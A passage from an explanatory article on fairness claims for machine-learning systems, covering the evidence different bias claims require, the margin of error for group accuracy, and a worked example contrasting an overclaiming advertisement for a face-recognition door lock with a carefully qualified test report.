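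| The system complies with discrimination law | Evidence of disadvantage where errors cause it, or of whether the system works | The legally relevant comparison, a justification for any disparity, and a search for less harmful alternatives |
| The system is free of societal bias | Evidence against one kind of unequal performance | Evidence about the labels, target, outputs and use, including harms that nobody has yet thought to measure |

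A company can realistically support the first four claims for a particular system and population. The fifth requires a legal judgement, which may change when the use changes. The last is so open-ended that no company should make it. A company could instead describe the particular harms it looked for and what it found.

Wrongful arrests show why the use of a system belongs in the last row. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports that by March 2026 at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US had involved a mistaken face-recognition match, and that most of the people arrested were Black. Unequal error rates contribute to such harms, but so do police officers who rely on a match from a grainy photograph. A better worst-group score might reduce false matches without changing what officers do with the ones that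 remain.

### How many people a test needs

Even the narrowest claim in the table is uncertain, because a different sample of people would give a somewhat different score. If a model is right about a share p of n people, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 88% accuracy on 100 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 6 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 94%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. Group DRO's score of 88.3% on the 180 blond men in the CelebA test set has a margin of nearly 5 points.

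The uncertainty in an accuracy gap combines the uncertainty in both groups' accuracies. Suppose a model is 94% accurate on 100 men and 88% accurate on 100 women. The gap is 6 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 14 points. A company could truthfully report no statistically significant difference, but it could not claim that the groups had equal accuracy. Even if a model scored exactly 88% in both groups, the company would need about 325 people in each to rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

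The formula assumes that each result is independent, which is why the IntelliVision order requires the number of different people as well as the number of images. Suppose a test uses 20 photographs of each of 50 people, and the system tends to recognise either all of a person's photographs or none of them. The margin for 88% accuracy would be about 9 points, the same as for 50 photographs, rather than the 2 points the formula gives for 1,000. Making more variants of the same faces would not reduce the margin.

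Reporting only the lowest score introduces another distortion. If a model is truly 88% accurate for each of ten groups, and the test includes 100 people from each, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 83% on average. A reader could mistake this chance variation for a real difference between groups. The lowest score can also be too high if a developer tries many models and reports the one with the best worst-group score, since that model may partly owe its score to luck. Testing the chosen model on data the developer didn't use to choose it corrects this second error.

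Even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant with enough data. As Weerts points out, someone still has to decide whether the difference matters in practice. The margin of error also accounts only for chance, not for consistent mistakes in the labels.

### A claim that the evidence can support

Suppose a company sells a door lock that recognises faces. It trained the lock's software with group DRO and then paid for an independent test. An overclaiming advertisement might read:

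> Our lock learned from millions of faces from around the world. Robust training makes it fair to everyone, with no racial or gender bias.

A better statement would be:

> In May 2026, an independent laboratory tested version 4.1 of our lock on 1,600 adults, 400 each of darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Volunteers reported their own sex, and staff matched their skin tone to a colour chart. Each person tried once to open their own lock and once to open the lock of someone else in their group, and staff recorded who was at the door each time. The lock recognised its owner least often among darker-skinned women (94%, plus or minus 2.3 points) and most often among lighter-skinned men (97%, plus or minus 1.7 points). The true gap could be as large as 6 points. The lock never opened for the wrong person, but the test was too small to rule out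 a false match rate of 0.7% in any group, or to show that the groups have similar rates. We did not test children, people over 70, poor lighting or attempts to fool the lock with a photograph, and we did not study how landlords use the lock's entry records.

The second statement lets a buyer judge whether the test fits their building. A care home, for example, would learn that the results do not cover most of its residents. The statement also defines how the company measures bias. The entry records matter because a landlord could use them to question some tenants about overnight guests more often than others, which no accuracy test of the lock would detect.

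The date and version number matter because a model's behaviour can change within a year while its name stays the same, as happened with GPT-4.1. Other products would need different details. A toxicity filter's developer should say who labelled the comments and whether they knew the dialects used in them. A hiring vendor should give separate results for each job, even though New York City's rules let it combine results across jobs.

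The company could add that it used group DRO to build the lock. But to claim that group DRO made the lock fairer, it would also have to test a version with standard training, using the same volunteers, and publish both sets of results for all four groups. It could also follow Słowik and Bottou's advice and compare each group's result with that of a separate model built for that group.
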